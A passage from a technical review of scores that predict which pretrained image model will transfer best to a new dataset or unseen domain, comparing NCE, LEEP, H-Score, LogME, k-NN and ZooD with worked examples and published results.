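3. For each image in the smaller part, find the 200 images in the larger part whose features are most similar. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors.
4. Predict the image's label from the labels of these neighbours. The share of correct predictions is the model's score.

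Nearest-neighbour classification requires no training. Sorkhei and colleagues report that changing the number of neighbours had little effect, and that three-fold cross-validation gave the same results as the single split. Still, 200 neighbours is a strange choice for some datasets. Caltech-101 has 30 training images per class, of which about 24 fall in the larger part of the split, so at least 176 of the 200 neighbours usually belong to other classes. The correct class can still be the most common if the other neighbours are divided among many classes, but a smaller number looks safer for small classes.

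For unseen-domain tests, Dong and colleagues changed the split to hold out one training domain at a time. They find each held-out image's neighbours in the other training domains and average the accuracies. When sketches are the test domain in PACS, for example, they predict a cartoon's label from its neighbours among the photographs and paintings. This is closer to the real task than a split that mixes the domains.

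A linear probe is a stronger baseline. It trains a linear head on the stored features of part of the target training set and measures accuracy on the rest. If the reference accuracies also come from linear probing, the baseline measures almost the same thing, and a transferability score can improve on it only by using less compute.

The baseline that takes the least computation is a fixed order of models, by size or by ImageNet accuracy, that stays the same for every dataset. Singh and colleagues built one mainly from model size, alternating between ResNets and DenseNets, and on average it beat every score they tested. For a fair comparison, researchers have to settle the order before they see the reference accuracies. Otherwise they can fit it to the benchmark.

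### Measures of agreement on five models

The table lists five of the 35 models that Dong and colleagues tested on NICO-Animals, the animal half of NICO. These five are here only to illustrate the arithmetic, so the results are not evidence about which score is better.

| Model | Reference accuracy (%) | NCE | H-Score | LogME | k-NN (%) | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 92.8 | -0.340 | 7.975 | 0.599 | 88.8 | -0.419 |
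| EfficientNet-B2 | 92.1 | -0.345 | 7.814 | 0.600 | 79.3 | -0.646 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 92.0 | -0.379 | 7.789 | 0.527 | 87.4 | -0.455 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.0 | -0.397 | 7.767 | 0.512 | 86.3 | -0.501 |
| Inception v3 | 88.7 | -0.450 | 7.748 | 0.519 | 84.3 | -0.460 |

Five measures of agreement give these results:

| Measure | NCE | H-Score | LogME | k-NN | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.18 | -0.12 |
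| Kendall's tau | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weighted tau | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Relative top-1 accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0.992 | 1 | 1 |
| Selection loss (points) | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how close the scores and accuracies come to a straight line. With $\bar S$ and $\bar T$ for the averages over the pool,

$$r = \frac{\sum_m (S_m-\bar S)(T_m-\bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (S_m-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (T_m-\bar T)^2}}.$$

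Agostinelli and colleagues point out that a low Pearson correlation doesn't prove that a ranking is bad. H-Score puts all five models in the right order but reaches only 0.70, because its largest gap is at the top and the largest accuracy gap is at the bottom. Pearson correlation is sensitive to outliers, and Inception v3 alone accounts for two thirds of the variance in accuracy. The result therefore depends heavily on the score given to the least accurate model, which nobody would choose.

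Singh and colleagues argue that the gap between two models' scores should reflect the gap in their accuracy, since a user may want to know whether a better-scoring model is worth the extra resources it needs. On a dataset of pets, they found that a LogME gap of 0.09 could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5 points or only 0.5. They propose correlating the score differences between pairs of models with the accuracy differences. However, if every pair is counted in both orders, this equals the ordinary Pearson correlation between scores and accuracies.

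**Kendall's tau** uses only the order of each pair:

$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sgn}(S_i-S_j)\,\operatorname{sgn}(T_i-T_j),$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Five models make ten pairs. LogME reverses ResNet-152 with EfficientNet-B2 and ResNet-50 with Inception v3, which gives (8 - 2)/10 = 0.6. The k-NN baseline puts EfficientNet-B2 below three less accurate models, so its tau is (7 - 3)/10 = 0.4. LEEP makes the same three mistakes, perhaps because of its dependence on the head's confidence, and also reverses ResNet-50 with Inception v3. Its tau is 0.2.

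Tau does not account for the size of the accuracy gaps between models. EfficientNet-B2 and ResNeXt-50 are only 0.1 points apart. If a new measurement reversed their order, LogME's tau would fall to 0.4 and k-NN's would rise to 0.6, putting k-NN ahead.

With few models, tau can also be large by chance. Random orderings have an average tau of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.41 for five models, 0.25 for ten and 0.12 for 35. A tau of 0.3 on one dataset with ten models is therefore weak evidence that a score works.

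**Weighted tau** counts mistakes near the top more heavily. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, designed it for comparing measures of importance in networks, such as links between web pages. On Wikipedia, ranking pages by incoming links and by PageRank gave nearly the same top pages but a tau of only 0.75, because the order of obscure pages is mostly noise. Weighted tau was 0.95. Without ties, its formula is

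$$\tau_w = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\operatorname{sgn}(S_i-S_j)\operatorname{sgn}(T_i-T_j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{1}{r_i+1}+\frac{1}{r_j+1},$$

where $r_i$ is the model's rank by accuracy, starting from 0 for the best. Reversing the best two models costs a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, and reversing the worst two of five costs 1/4 + 1/5 = 0.45. LogME makes both mistakes. The ten weights add up to 9.13, so its weighted tau is 1 - 2 × 1.95/9.13 = 0.57.

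Papers differ in how they compute weighted Kendall's tau. Agostinelli and colleagues take the ranks from the accuracies, as above. Vigna suggests this when one list is the truth, and otherwise computes tau twice, using the ranks from each list in turn, and averages the results. Averaging would raise k-NN from 0.50 to 0.57, level with LogME to two decimals. The formula Singh and colleagues print divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which would give a perfect ranking of their 11 models a tau of only 0.55. They report values up to 0.99, so their calculations must have used the total weight.

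Claßen and colleagues object that weighted tau favours pools with one dominant model. In a pool of 11, a score that puts the best model first and orders the other ten at random has an expected weighted tau of 0.40, compared with 0.18 for plain tau. Weighted tau also gives its largest weight to the order of the best two models, whose measured accuracies are often too close to rank reliably.

**Relative top-1 accuracy** and **selection loss** consider only the model with the highest score. If $k$ is that model,

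$$\text{Rel@1} = \frac{T_k}{\max_m T_m}, \qquad \text{selection loss} = \max_m T_m - T_k .$$

LogME scores EfficientNet-B2 0.001 higher than ResNet-152, so choosing the model with the highest LogME score loses 0.7 points of accuracy. Choosing by LEEP loses none, although LEEP has the lowest tau of the five. For someone who will fine-tune only one model, selection loss is the most useful measure because it is the accuracy lost by relying on the score.

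Relative top-1 accuracy can make a poor choice look good, since even the worst model in the example would get 0.956. Selection loss is easier to interpret, but it needs a comparison with chance, since a random choice among these five models loses 1.5 points on average. Both measures also depend on a single pick, which can be lucky. ResNet-152 is the largest of the five networks, so choosing by size alone would also have selected it. Averaging over many datasets reduces the effect of luck. For a user who plans to fine-tune three models, the relevant loss is that of the best model among the three highest-ranked.

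### Ranking models and ranking datasets

All of these measures can also compare target datasets for one fixed model, as in the first LEEP experiments. This differs from the user's task, which is to compare several models on one dataset.

Sorkhei and colleagues ran both tests. In the first, they measured agreement across 12 target datasets for models pre-trained on each of four source datasets. In the second, they measured agreement across 11 ImageNet architectures on each target dataset. The table gives the average weighted tau and includes the number of classes as a baseline, which predicts higher accuracy for tasks with fewer classes.

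| Score | Across datasets | Across architectures |
|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| LEEP | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| H-Score | -0.43 | 0.10 |
| LogME | -0.47 | 0.37 |
| k-NN | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Number of classes | 0.55 | Not applicable |

The number of classes explains much of the first column. As it rises, accuracy and LEEP tend to fall, but LogME and H-Score tend to rise, so they rank the datasets in roughly the reverse order of accuracy. This does not affect the second column, where the classes are the same for every model.

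LEEP has the highest value in the first column but ranks fourth of the five scores in the second. Pooling all model-dataset pairs into one correlation can also mislead, because large differences in difficulty between datasets can hide a score's failure to rank the models within each dataset.

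## Results on unseen image domains

Most of the evidence on how NCE, LEEP, H-Score and LogME perform on unseen image domains comes from the ZooD study by Dong and colleagues. They scored 35 models on seven sets of images and published every score and accuracy, so readers can check their conclusions.

### The models and the protocol

The candidate pool has three groups. Twelve models have different architectures, from MobileNet v2 to Swin-B, and were trained on ImageNet with ordinary supervised learning. Another ten are ResNet-50s pre-trained on ImageNet in other ways. Two of these used adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, and eight used self-supervised learning. The remaining 13 were pre-trained on larger datasets. Eight are convolutional networks trained with extra photographs from Flickr or Instagram, three are transformers trained on a version of ImageNet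 with about 22,000 classes, and two are CLIP encoders.

Dong and colleagues measured accuracy by leave-one-domain-out testing with linear probing. They compared these accuracies with NCE and LEEP scores for the 25 models that have a usable head, and with the other scores for all 35 models. They also included a k-NN baseline and their own new score, ZooD.

The table gives the weighted tau between each score and accuracy. ZooD appears twice because its values differ between the two pools.

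| Dataset | H-Score (35) | LogME (35) | k-NN (35) | ZooD (35) | NCE (25) | LEEP (25) | ZooD (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| VLCS | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Office-Home | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| TerraIncognita | -0.20 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 | -0.44 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| DomainNet | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
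| NICO-Animals | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| NICO-Vehicles | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

LogME ranked the models well on five of the seven sets, but its ranking on TerraIncognita was no better than chance. NCE was less consistent, with 0.94 on Office-Home and -0.44 on TerraIncognita, the lowest value in the table. Its 0.32 on VLCS is less worrying, because 24 of the 25 models have accuracies between 73.9% and 79.1% on that set, so small measurement errors could reorder many of them.

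H-Score's results partly reflect numerical errors. The score can't be negative or exceed the number of classes minus one, which is 6 for PACS and 9 for TerraIncognita. But the published scores include 6.188 for the CLIP ResNet-50 on PACS, 19.076 for the transformer BEiT-B on TerraIncognita, and -0.153 for another transformer. The likely cause is inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix, a problem that shrinkage is meant to prevent.

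### What the user would have lost

The published scores also show which model each method would have selected. The next table gives the selection loss in percentage points, measured against the best of the 25 models for NCE and LEEP and the best of all 35 for the others. The last column gives the loss from always choosing the larger CLIP encoder, a ViT-B/16, regardless of the scores.

| Dataset | NCE | LEEP | H-Score | LogME | k-NN | ZooD | Always CLIP |
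|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VLCS | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Office-Home | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 13.4 | 13.5 | 13.8 | 8.1 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| DomainNet | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| NICO-Animals | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NICO-Vehicles | 0 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 2.3 | 3.0 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |

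LogME picked the best model on five sets, and on each of the other two its pick lost about eight points relative to the best model. On TerraIncognita, NCE, LEEP and H-Score did worse than a random pick, which would lose 8.4 points on average among the 25 models and 12.9 among all 35. H-Score lost 30 points on PACS because of the CLIP ResNet-50's impossible score. Without that model, H-Score's pick would have lost 4.5 points.

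The ZooD entry for Office-Home is uncertain. The published scores rank a ResNeXt-101 slightly above Swin-B (0.312 to 0.306), but Dong and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.6% for ZooD's top choice, which is Swin-B's accuracy. If ZooD did choose Swin-B, its loss on Office-Home was zero and its average loss was 1.5 points.

Always using CLIP beat every score in the table. CLIP was a reasonable choice in 2022 even without seeing these accuracies. The ZooD paper cites earlier evidence that CLIP's training on image-text pairs makes it robust to distribution shifts. Results from a pool with one such dominant model are weak evidence of how well a score would choose among closer competitors.

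### ZooD's own score

ZooD, by Dong and colleagues, scores a model by learning a relationship between features and labels on some domains and testing whether it holds on another. For example, if sketches are the test domain in PACS, the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons.

1. Hold out one training domain, such as cartoons. Call its features $\Phi'$ and its labels $y'$, and call those of the remaining training domains $\Phi$ and $y$.
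2. Fit LogME's Bayesian regression to $\Phi$ and $y$, including its two precisions.
3. Compute the likelihood of the held-out labels under this fit. Its logarithm is the log evidence for all the training domains together minus the log evidence for the domains used in the fit, with the precisions unchanged.
4. Fit a multivariate normal distribution to $\Phi$ and compute the density of the held-out features under it. The density is low if the cartoons' features lie far from those of the photographs and paintings.
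5. Add the two logarithms, with a weight $\lambda$ that puts them on a similar scale:

$$\log p(y'\,|\,\Phi', y, \Phi) + \lambda \log p(\Phi'\,|\,\Phi).$$

6. Repeat with each training domain held out in turn, and average the results.

The earlier one-feature example shows the difference from LogME. Two photographs of cats have the values 1 and 3, and two of dogs have 7 and 9. With centred features and labels, the regression predicts a label of about 0.144 times the distance from the photographs' mean of 5. Suppose the unseen domain contains one cartoon cat and one cartoon dog. In model A they have the values 2 and 8, so the regression predicts their labels well, and the log-likelihood per cartoon is 0.65. In model B the cartoon style adds 6 to both values, giving 8 and 14. The regression misclassifies the cartoon cat as a dog, and the log-likelihood per cartoon falls to -5.14.

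LogME applied to all six images at once also gives model A a higher score, 0.17 against -0.60 for model B. The gap is much smaller than ZooD's because LogME's regression is fitted to the cartoons as well, whereas ZooD's is fitted only to the photographs and then has to predict the cartoons' labels. The density term is also higher for model A, with an average logarithm of -2.52 for its cartoons against -4.32 for model B's.

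Dong and colleagues give a theoretical argument for holding out domains. In their linear regression, some features determine the label in every domain, while the other features' relationship to them changes at random between domains. A model that uses only the features that determine the label has the lowest expected squared error on a new domain. They call this setting an over-simplification.

The density term is harder to justify. Multiplying every feature by 10 lowers the log density by 2.3 per feature for each image, although a linear head could still reach the same accuracy. A shift in the features also doesn't have to hurt accuracy. *Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of each domain's feature distribution lies where another domain has practically no images. On TerraIncognita, this share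 ranged from 0.21 to 0.89 across the same 35 models. ResNet-152 generally had a larger shift than ResNet-50 but was more accurate on the unseen domains.

The density term may have mattered little on some datasets. On NICO-Animals, the published ZooD and LogME scores differ by less than 0.03 for 34 of the 35 models.

ZooD had a lower weighted tau than NCE on Office-Home, and a lower one than k-NN, NCE and LEEP on DomainNet. Dong and colleagues attribute the DomainNet result to the regression's assumption that errors are normally distributed. They argue that the error from this assumption is negligible on small datasets compared with the error from having few images, but that it is the main source of error on a dataset as large as DomainNet. This would also explain LogME's poor result there.

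The number of classes fits the results at least as well as the number of images does. NCE beat ZooD on Office-Home but lost badly to it on TerraIncognita. Office-Home has fewer images than TerraIncognita, but it has 65 classes instead of 10. With 345 classes, the regression's one-hot labels are almost all zeros. This explanation is also a guess, because only two of the datasets have more than ten classes.

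### Cross-domain validation and fixed orders

Dong and colleagues applied the scores in different ways, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores themselves. They tested ZooD and k-NN across the training domains but computed NCE, LEEP, H-Score and LogME on the pooled training domains. ZooD improved on LogME's weighted tau by 0.44 on TerraIncognita and 0.11 on DomainNet, but by at most 0.03 on the other five sets. Most of its advantage therefore appears where the pooled scores failed.

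Pooling could plausibly fail on TerraIncognita because each camera photographs the same background repeatedly, and some animals are more common at some cameras. Features that identify the camera can therefore help predict the animal in the pooled images, which would raise LogME and H-Score, but these features are useless at a new location. Only the two methods with cross-domain validation had a clearly positive weighted tau.

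The other scores could use the same validation. For example, LEEP could estimate how source labels translate into target labels on two domains, then evaluate the predictions on a third. The ZooD comparison does not include this version, so LEEP's result on TerraIncognita is evidence against pooled LEEP, and a cross-domain LEEP might do better.

The seven sets also provide fewer than seven independent tests, because the models rank almost the same on NICO-Animals and NICO-Vehicles. No two of the first ten models in the published tables swap order between these two sets, and over all 35 models, Kendall's tau between the two accuracy rankings is about 0.9. A score that works on one set will therefore almost certainly work on the other.

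This similarity suggests a simple baseline of ranking the models by their accuracy on one benchmark and reusing that order everywhere. The table compares the NICO-Animals order with two scores, using plain Kendall's tau over all 35 models.

| Ranking | PACS | TerraIncognita |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order from NICO-Animals accuracy | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| LogME | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| ZooD | Not compared | 0.40 |

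LogME beat the fixed order on PACS, so it gained some useful information from the PACS images. On TerraIncognita, an order based on ordinary animal photographs was better than both LogME and ZooD, even though it used no TerraIncognita images. Someone has to measure the accuracies for the fixed order once, but users can then look them up in a published table.

An average over test domains can hide large differences between them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning*, compared pre-trained models on TerraIncognita's four locations and found that no model was best in every location. They kept the networks fixed and trained one shared layer to translate ImageNet outputs into animal classes, so their ranking depends on the models' original classification heads as well as their features. Still, a user usually has one new location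 in mind, and the model with the best average may not be the best there.

### Full fine-tuning can change the ranking

Dong and colleagues used full fine-tuning only for ZooD's top-ranked models, with these results.

| Dataset | Linear probing (%) | Full fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.0 | 90.6 |
| VLCS | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Office-Home | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 37.3 | about 52.6 |

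They conclude that for a model suited to the task, training only the head generalizes better than full fine-tuning. Results from one model per dataset can't establish this or show whether any score would rank 35 fully fine-tuned models correctly.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why full fine-tuning can do worse on new domains. The backbone's weights change only in response to the training images. In a simple linear network, the backbone therefore processes any direction absent from the training data as it did before. Meanwhile, the head adjusts to the altered features, so it no longer suits the unaltered ones.

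A network with two inputs and one feature shows the effect. The correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$, and the network computes $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head. Pre-training has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, which is ideal. The input $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data but varies in the new domain.

Linear probing gives $v = 2$ and the correct output everywhere. Full fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and $b_1$. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of -1, and training stops when $vb_1 = 2$, at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. Since $b_2$ is still 1, the network computes about $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$, which is wrong on the new domain even though it fits the training data perfectly.

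If full fine-tuning starts from the linear probe's head, with $v = 2$, there is no training error, so fine-tuning changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the head first and the whole network afterwards. They tested the three methods on ten distribution shifts, mostly with ResNet-50s. The table gives average accuracies and the results on DomainNet, where they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clipart and paintings.

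| Method | Same distribution (%) | Shifted test sets (%) | DomainNet, shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |

Linear probing outperformed full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the original data closely. The direct evidence of distortion is modest. On one animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution and those of shifted images by similar amounts, on average 0.0188 and 0.0167 respectively.

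This theory requires the pre-trained features to be good already, which matters when choosing a model. On the same animal dataset, Kumar and colleagues compared MoCo-v2 with a checkpoint of the older MoCo-v1 that was 10% less accurate on ImageNet. Switching from linear probing to full fine-tuning lowered MoCo-v2's accuracy on the shifted images from 82.2% to 77.8% but raised MoCo-v1's from 66% to 71%, cutting the gap from about 16 points to 7. The ImageNet ResNet-50 and the CLIP encoder showed the same pattern on PACS, with the gap shrinking from 29 points to about five.

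When gaps shrink this much, closely ranked models can change order. *PACE* (2024), a paper on adapting large models by training few weights, tested several backbones, including a Swin transformer and a vision transformer pre-trained on the web dataset LAION-2B, on five domain-adaptation test sets. One of these two averaged 51.2% with linear probing and the other 48.7%. With full fine-tuning, the first dropped to 37.4% and the second to 39.0%, reversing their order. The second gap is small enough that a repeat of the experiment might not reproduce the reversal.

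A larger comparison supports the same conclusion, although it doesn't strictly use unseen domains. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 self-supervised models on ImageNet by linear probing, k-NN and fine-tuning on three amounts of data. The linear-probing and k-NN rankings had a correlation of 0.99. Full fine-tuning on all the data agreed least with the other methods, with an average correlation of 0.79.

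Marks and colleagues then adapted the models to eleven other datasets. Linear probing on ImageNet was the best overall predictor of how the models ranked on these datasets, but fine-tuning on 1% or 10% of ImageNet was a better predictor of accuracy after full fine-tuning. Every model was either a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16, and all were trained with standard settings, which may have put some at a disadvantage.

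The weighted taus in the ZooD study apply to training only a linear head. They are weak evidence about full fine-tuning, especially when the leading models are close.

### Other tests of the scores

In *The Performance of Transferability Metrics does not Translate to Medical Tasks*, Chaves, Bissoto and colleagues (2023) fully fine-tuned ten ImageNet models on each of three tasks: classifying skin lesions, breast tissue and brain tumours. They used 75 combinations of settings per model and task, training 2,250 networks in total. They then tested each one on a second dataset for the same disease, drawn from a different source.

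NCE and LEEP did very well on two of the three second datasets, and both had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 on breast tissue. But Chaves and colleagues used the second dataset's labels to compute these scores on models they had already fine-tuned. The source and target labels were then the same two classes, so NCE and LEEP mostly measured whether the model's predictions were correct. A user choosing a model before fine-tuning has neither the tuned model nor the test labels, so the high correlations are no evidence that NCE or LEEP can guide that choice.

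A limited search found no test from 2024 to 2026 of all four scores on unseen image domains. The newest models in the ZooD pool date from 2021, so it is an open question how the scores would rank more recent encoders, such as the self-supervised DINOv2.

### Predicting transfer from feature geometry

More recent work tries to predict transfer without any target images. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, study the shape of each source class in feature space. The feature vectors of all the images of one class form a cloud of points. Their method measures how many random directions of the feature space are needed before the clouds can be separated by a linear classifier at least half the time. For $P$ classes, this number is

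$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions each cloud spreads in, giving most weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that spread relative to the cloud's centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and falls when the network compresses a class more than separation requires.

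A small effective dimension makes the source classes easier to separate, but Chou and colleagues found that it predicts worse transfer to new classes. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of settings. All had a test accuracy between 88% and 95%, yet their linear probing results on CIFAR-100 varied widely. Networks with a higher effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10 tended to do better. They interpret this to mean that a network that compresses its classes too much has specialised in a few features that suit only those classes.

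The paper then applied this to ImageNet models in the PyTorch library, where 20 architectures have an older set of weights and a newer one with higher ImageNet accuracy. For each architecture, it predicted that the weights with both the higher dimension and the higher utility would transfer better to nine other datasets, and it made no prediction when the two measures disagreed. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. The paper's text gives the number of architectures compared as 15, but its table lists 14, which matches 126 comparisons across nine datasets.

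Chou and colleagues contrast this with 37% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy. That percentage corresponds to 67 of 180 comparisons, which would cover all 20 architectures. Always choosing the older weights is a better baseline. According to their table, it would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometry did better than this rule only because it correctly preferred the newer weights for one architecture, a WideResNet. On the two largest vision transformers, it was right in only 5 of 18 comparisons.

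The method also addresses a different problem from the ZooD study. Here, "out of distribution" means new classes, with a linear head trained on labelled images from the new dataset. When Chou and colleagues kept the classes the same and corrupted the images with noise or blur, the geometric pattern no longer held, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor. Because the measures use only source images, they are another way to rank models in a fixed order, whatever the target. They have not been shown to work across different architectures.

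### Overlap with the pre-training data

A domain that is missing from the adaptation data may still be well represented in the pre-training data. CLIP was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which include sketches, cartoons and clipart. When sketches are the held-out domain in PACS, the linear head has not been trained on them, but the CLIP backbone probably has.

The accuracies of Dong and colleagues show how much the pre-training data can matter. The table compares three ResNet-50s, with linear probing throughout.

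| Pre-training data | PACS (%) | DomainNet (%) | TerraIncognita (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.9 | 31.1 | 31.0 |
| ImageNet and Flickr photographs | 75.7 | 38.3 | 32.5 |
| ImageNet and Instagram photographs | 91.7 | 46.3 | 36.0 |

The Instagram model gained about 25 points on PACS but only five on TerraIncognita, whose pictures come from automatic wildlife cameras and are less likely to resemble web photographs. The training methods also differ, so the data may not account for the whole gain. Chen and colleagues also found that, in the same pool, the relationship between features and labels changed less between domains when there was more pre-training data.

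*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* tested two explanations for such gains. One is that models do well on test images that resemble their pre-training images. For each test image in five DomainBed datasets, the researchers found the most similar image in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, and compared this similarity with the accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP-based model. The relationship was fairly weak, even though LAION-400M contains images from the test domains.

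The other explanation is that the model needs to have learned the link between the image and its label. The researchers measured this before fine-tuning, as the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the image and for a caption such as "a photo of a dog". This alignment predicted the final accuracy much better. Accuracy was close to zero for some of the least aligned images and nearly perfect for the best aligned.

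They then divided the five datasets into well-aligned and poorly aligned images. Every adaptation method they tested did badly on the poorly aligned images, and recent methods did no better there than older ones. On the well-aligned images, some methods beat a model trained on the test domain.

The alignment result suggests that much of the accuracy on these benchmarks is determined before adaptation begins. It doesn't prove that memorised or duplicated images cause high accuracy, because low alignment can also mean that an image is blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, which would make it hard for any model.

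In the ZooD results, the larger CLIP encoder is first or tied for first on six of the seven sets, so a score can do well largely by ranking CLIP highly, since CLIP already handles these classes and styles. That helps a user whose new domain looks like pictures from the web, but the results may carry over less well to images from a factory camera or a microscope. TerraIncognita is a better guide for those images. Even CLIP reached only 40.0% on it with linear probing, and none of the four scores ranked the models usefully.

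## Results on images unlike the pre-training data

The scores may fail on targets such as satellite photographs or tissue slides, because the features and source labels come from a model that learned from very different images. This can happen even though users adapt the model on the same kind of image they will later use it for. The evidence consists of one very large comparison, mostly on photographs, and several smaller medical studies.

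### Varying the domain, the task and the architecture

Sorkhei and colleagues ran more than 42,000 experiments on 16 datasets, with 11 architectures and 23 measures. They fine-tuned the models in four settings:

- **Domain and task.** They transferred networks pre-trained on ImageNet, plant and animal species, scenes or birds to 12 target datasets.
- **Domain only.** They transferred a model to the kinds of image in DomainNet, which all have the same 345 classes. The source was ImageNet in one run and one of DomainNet's own six domains in each of six others.
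- **Number of classes only.** They removed classes step by step from datasets of birds, scenes and objects.
- **Architecture only.** They compared 11 ImageNet models, seven convolutional networks and four transformers, on each of the 12 targets.

The table gives the average weighted tau with final accuracy, adding the second and third settings to the results given earlier.

| What varies | What the score ranks | NCE | LEEP | H-Score | LogME | k-NN |
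|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain and task | 12 datasets | 0.59 | 0.64 | -0.43 | -0.47 | 0.60 |
| Domain only | 5 or 6 kinds of image | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Number of classes only | Subsets of one dataset | 0.98 | 0.98 | -0.71 | -0.24 | 0.98 |
| Architecture only | 11 models | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.60 |

LogME and H-Score do best among the transferability scores when only the domain changes, but worst when the task changes too. The k-NN baseline is at or near the top in every row. Only the bottom row corresponds to choosing a model for a given dataset.

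### Why LogME and H-Score change places

The number of classes explains most of the reversal for H-Score. The correlation in the top row pools 12 targets that range from five grades of eye disease to 555 kinds of bird. As the number of classes grows, H-Score's maximum rises from 4 to 554, while accuracy tends to fall.

If this explanation is right, H-Score should do badly when only the number of classes changes and recover when that number is fixed. It does both, with correlations of -0.71 in the third row and 0.63 on DomainNet. Ibrahim and colleagues' results also support the explanation. When they used relative accuracy, which rises with the number of classes as H-Score does, the original H-Score correlated with it at 0.88 and 0.95 for their two networks.

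The explanation is less complete for LogME. Its value for useless features also rises with the number of classes, from -0.61 for five equally common classes to 1.74 for 555. But more classes also make the labels harder to fit, which lowers LogME and partly cancels the rise. This would explain why varying the number of classes alone gives only -0.24. Some other difference between the 12 datasets must contribute to the -0.47.

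The good results on DomainNet are also uncertain. Each run ranks only five or six kinds of image, so chance alone can produce a large tau. LogME's tau ranges from 0.11 to 0.87 across the seven runs, which are not independent because they share most of their targets.

### Aerial and retinal photographs

Most of the 12 target datasets show animals, objects or scenes, much like ImageNet. The clearest exceptions are a set of aerial photographs and a set of retinal photographs. Sorkhei and colleagues report results in enough detail to compare these two datasets with the other ten when only the architecture varies.

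| Score | Average of the other ten | Aerial | Retinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCE | 0.59 | -0.66 | 0.25 |
| LEEP | 0.35 | -0.36 | 0.08 |
| H-Score | 0.14 | -0.16 | -0.01 |
| LogME | 0.41 | -0.26 | 0.59 |
| k-NN | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

All four scores have a negative correlation on the aerial photographs. The dataset has 5,000 training images, so a shortage of images probably isn't the cause. NCE's correlation falls furthest, perhaps because an ImageNet head has no suitable labels for a view from above. LogME does well on the retinal photographs, however, so it doesn't always fail on unfamiliar images.

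These results cover only two datasets, with 11 models each. Plain tau has a standard deviation of about 0.24 across random orderings of 11 models, so NCE's -0.66 is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the values closer to zero could be.

### Final accuracy and the gain from pre-training

Sorkhei and colleagues also tested how well each score predicts the relative gain, the share of final accuracy that comes from pre-training. They computed each score for the pre-trained network, $S$, and for a randomly initialised one, $S_0$, and used $(S-S_0)/S$ as the predictor.

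| What varies | NCE | LEEP | H-Score | LogME | k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
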